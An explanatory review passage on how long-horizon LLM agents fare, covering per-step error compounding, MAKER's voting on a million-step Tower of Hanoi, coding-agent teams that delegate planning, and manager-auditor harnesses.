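Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

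If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at one half, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time can manage about 69 steps. Raising that accuracy to just 99.9% makes the horizon ten times longer, at about 693 steps. By this formula, a horizon of 15 steps implies about 95.5% accuracy per step, clearly below the near-perfect accuracy on the first turn.

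Accuracy fell partly because the models were reading their own earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors in later turns. Removing the earlier turns reduced this effect, and models that reasoned before answering didn't show it. Reasoning models could also do many more steps in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a turn with 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

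So an agent may have a short horizon because it makes slips in following a plan, even a perfect one. Dividing the work among fresh workers helps with these slips, because each worker starts without the others' mistakes in its memory. But adding numbers is much simpler than real work, and current models are considerably better than the ones tested.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi as finely as possible. Their system, MAKER, solved it with a separate agent call for every move. Each agent received the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and replied with the next move and the new position. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers.

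At least three agents answered each step, and more joined in until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. The system threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were often signs of confusion. If p is the chance that one answer is right, k the required lead and n the number of steps, and if all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, then:

chance of no errors = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−n)

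If one answer in a thousand is wrong, the chance of making 1,048,575 moves without an error is practically zero when the winning answer needs a lead of one vote, 35% when it needs two and 99.9% when it needs three. The actual run had no errors, although one move took 18 rounds of voting. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would need only slightly more votes per step.

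MAKER shows that workers can have an extremely short horizon if the plan is good enough. But its voting depends on agents giving exactly the same answer, which is easy for moving a disk and hard for a design decision with several acceptable answers. Meyerson and colleagues also assumed that somebody had already divided the task into steps. They ask whether some important problems can't be divided this way, or would take too much computation to divide. In an early trial, agents that divided problems themselves did well at multiplying large numbers, but people have known how to divide multiplication into steps for centuries.

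### What extra planning buys

Newer experiments vary how much agents plan and measure the effect on the result. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (October 2026) had agents rebuild 200 programs, giving them a working copy of each program and its documentation but not its source code. A lead agent could delegate planning, programming, testing or all three to worker agents. Teams did better than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much.

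Delegating only the planning gave results as good as delegating everything, at half the cost. Each extra dollar spent this way improved results about 1.6 times as much as in the next best arrangement.

Planning here mostly meant running the program with different inputs to find out what it does. This work is easy to divide, and adding more planning workers kept improving the results. The benefit of adding programmers leveled off after four, because the lead had to combine more and more separate files. The planning workers didn't have to be very capable. With a much cheaper model in that role, the team kept 47.5% of the improvement for 13.9% of the added cost.

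On another test, agents started with the file layout and an outline of each function. Delegating the programming helped most there, presumably because the outline already contained most of the plan. That test has only 16 tasks, and the models already do very well on it.

These results suggest that a large total planning effort can consist of many short steps. But the lead still had to combine the workers' findings into one design, which is the part most likely to contain the longest planning step.

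Samway and colleagues also found that a team with cheap models as programmers did worse than the lead working alone. At Cursor, cheap workers wrote a database that passed every test. The models and tasks were different, but Cursor's planners also had the manual to draw on and wrote detailed, explicit instructions for each worker. A cheap worker probably needs the planner to do more of the thinking in advance.

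Some evidence suggests that a plan has to suit the model that carries it out. *DCAS* (2026) reports that a small model scored 57.8% with plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 54.2% and 56.0% with plans from the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. Opus may have left out steps that the small model needed spelled out but Opus itself would not. The difference is small and might instead come from the software that ran the agents, which may suit Sonnet better.

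Planning can also raise or lower the cost of execution. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), adding planning cut the cost of one model's runs by about 26%, because fewer of them ran too long. It raised the cost by 75% for a smaller model from the same family, because that model had often stopped early and now kept working.

How good a plan looks is a poor guide to whether it will work. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compares plan ratings with agents' success on simulated household tasks. The correlation was no higher than 0.181, so the ratings accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success. With one model, the highest-rated type of plan succeeded 64% of the time, while a lower-rated type succeeded 91% of the time. Schraagen's experts similarly produced designs that looked well organized but were weak in content.

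An agent can also work without a full plan. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a manager that chooses one subtask at a time. A worker with a blank memory does the subtask, and an auditor checks what has actually changed. The manager sees only the auditors' reports and its own record of what is finished, never the work. With this arrangement, the share of tasks completed by the model Qwen 3.7-Plus rose from 51.8% to 80.7% on one test of computer work, but only from 2.8% to 8.3% on a harder test.

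This is strong evidence that a planner can work from written records, at least on tasks where an auditor can tell what has been done. The system introduced auditing and planning in small steps together, so some of the gain may come from the auditing.

### Which quantity each case measures

Most of these figures are for total planning effort, and usually only for part of it.

| Case | What the figures measure | What they leave out |
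|---|---|---|
| Rajasekaran's music program | Total planning effort, top level only | Detailed planning during the build |
| Cursor's browser | No quantity directly, but it shows prior experience being gained from a first version | The agents' planning time and the staff's time |
| Cursor's SQLite | Total planning effort by the agents, in dollars | The manual and Cursor's earlier experience |
| Greenblatt's projects | Total planning effort by the human | The agents' own planning |
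| Sinha and colleagues, MAKER | None, since the researchers supplied the plan | All planning |
| Samway and colleagues | The benefit of more total planning effort | How long the lead takes to combine the findings |

Nobody measured the longest planning step in human hours. The closest figure is Rajasekaran's 4.7 minutes, the time one planner took to write the whole specification by itself. Converting that to human hours would require timing a skilled person as they wrote an equally good specification from the same one-sentence prompt. If that took two working days, it would be well within the week-long horizon of current agents. But the builder may have faced a harder design decision during its two hours of work, and the log doesn't separate time spent on design from time spent on programming.
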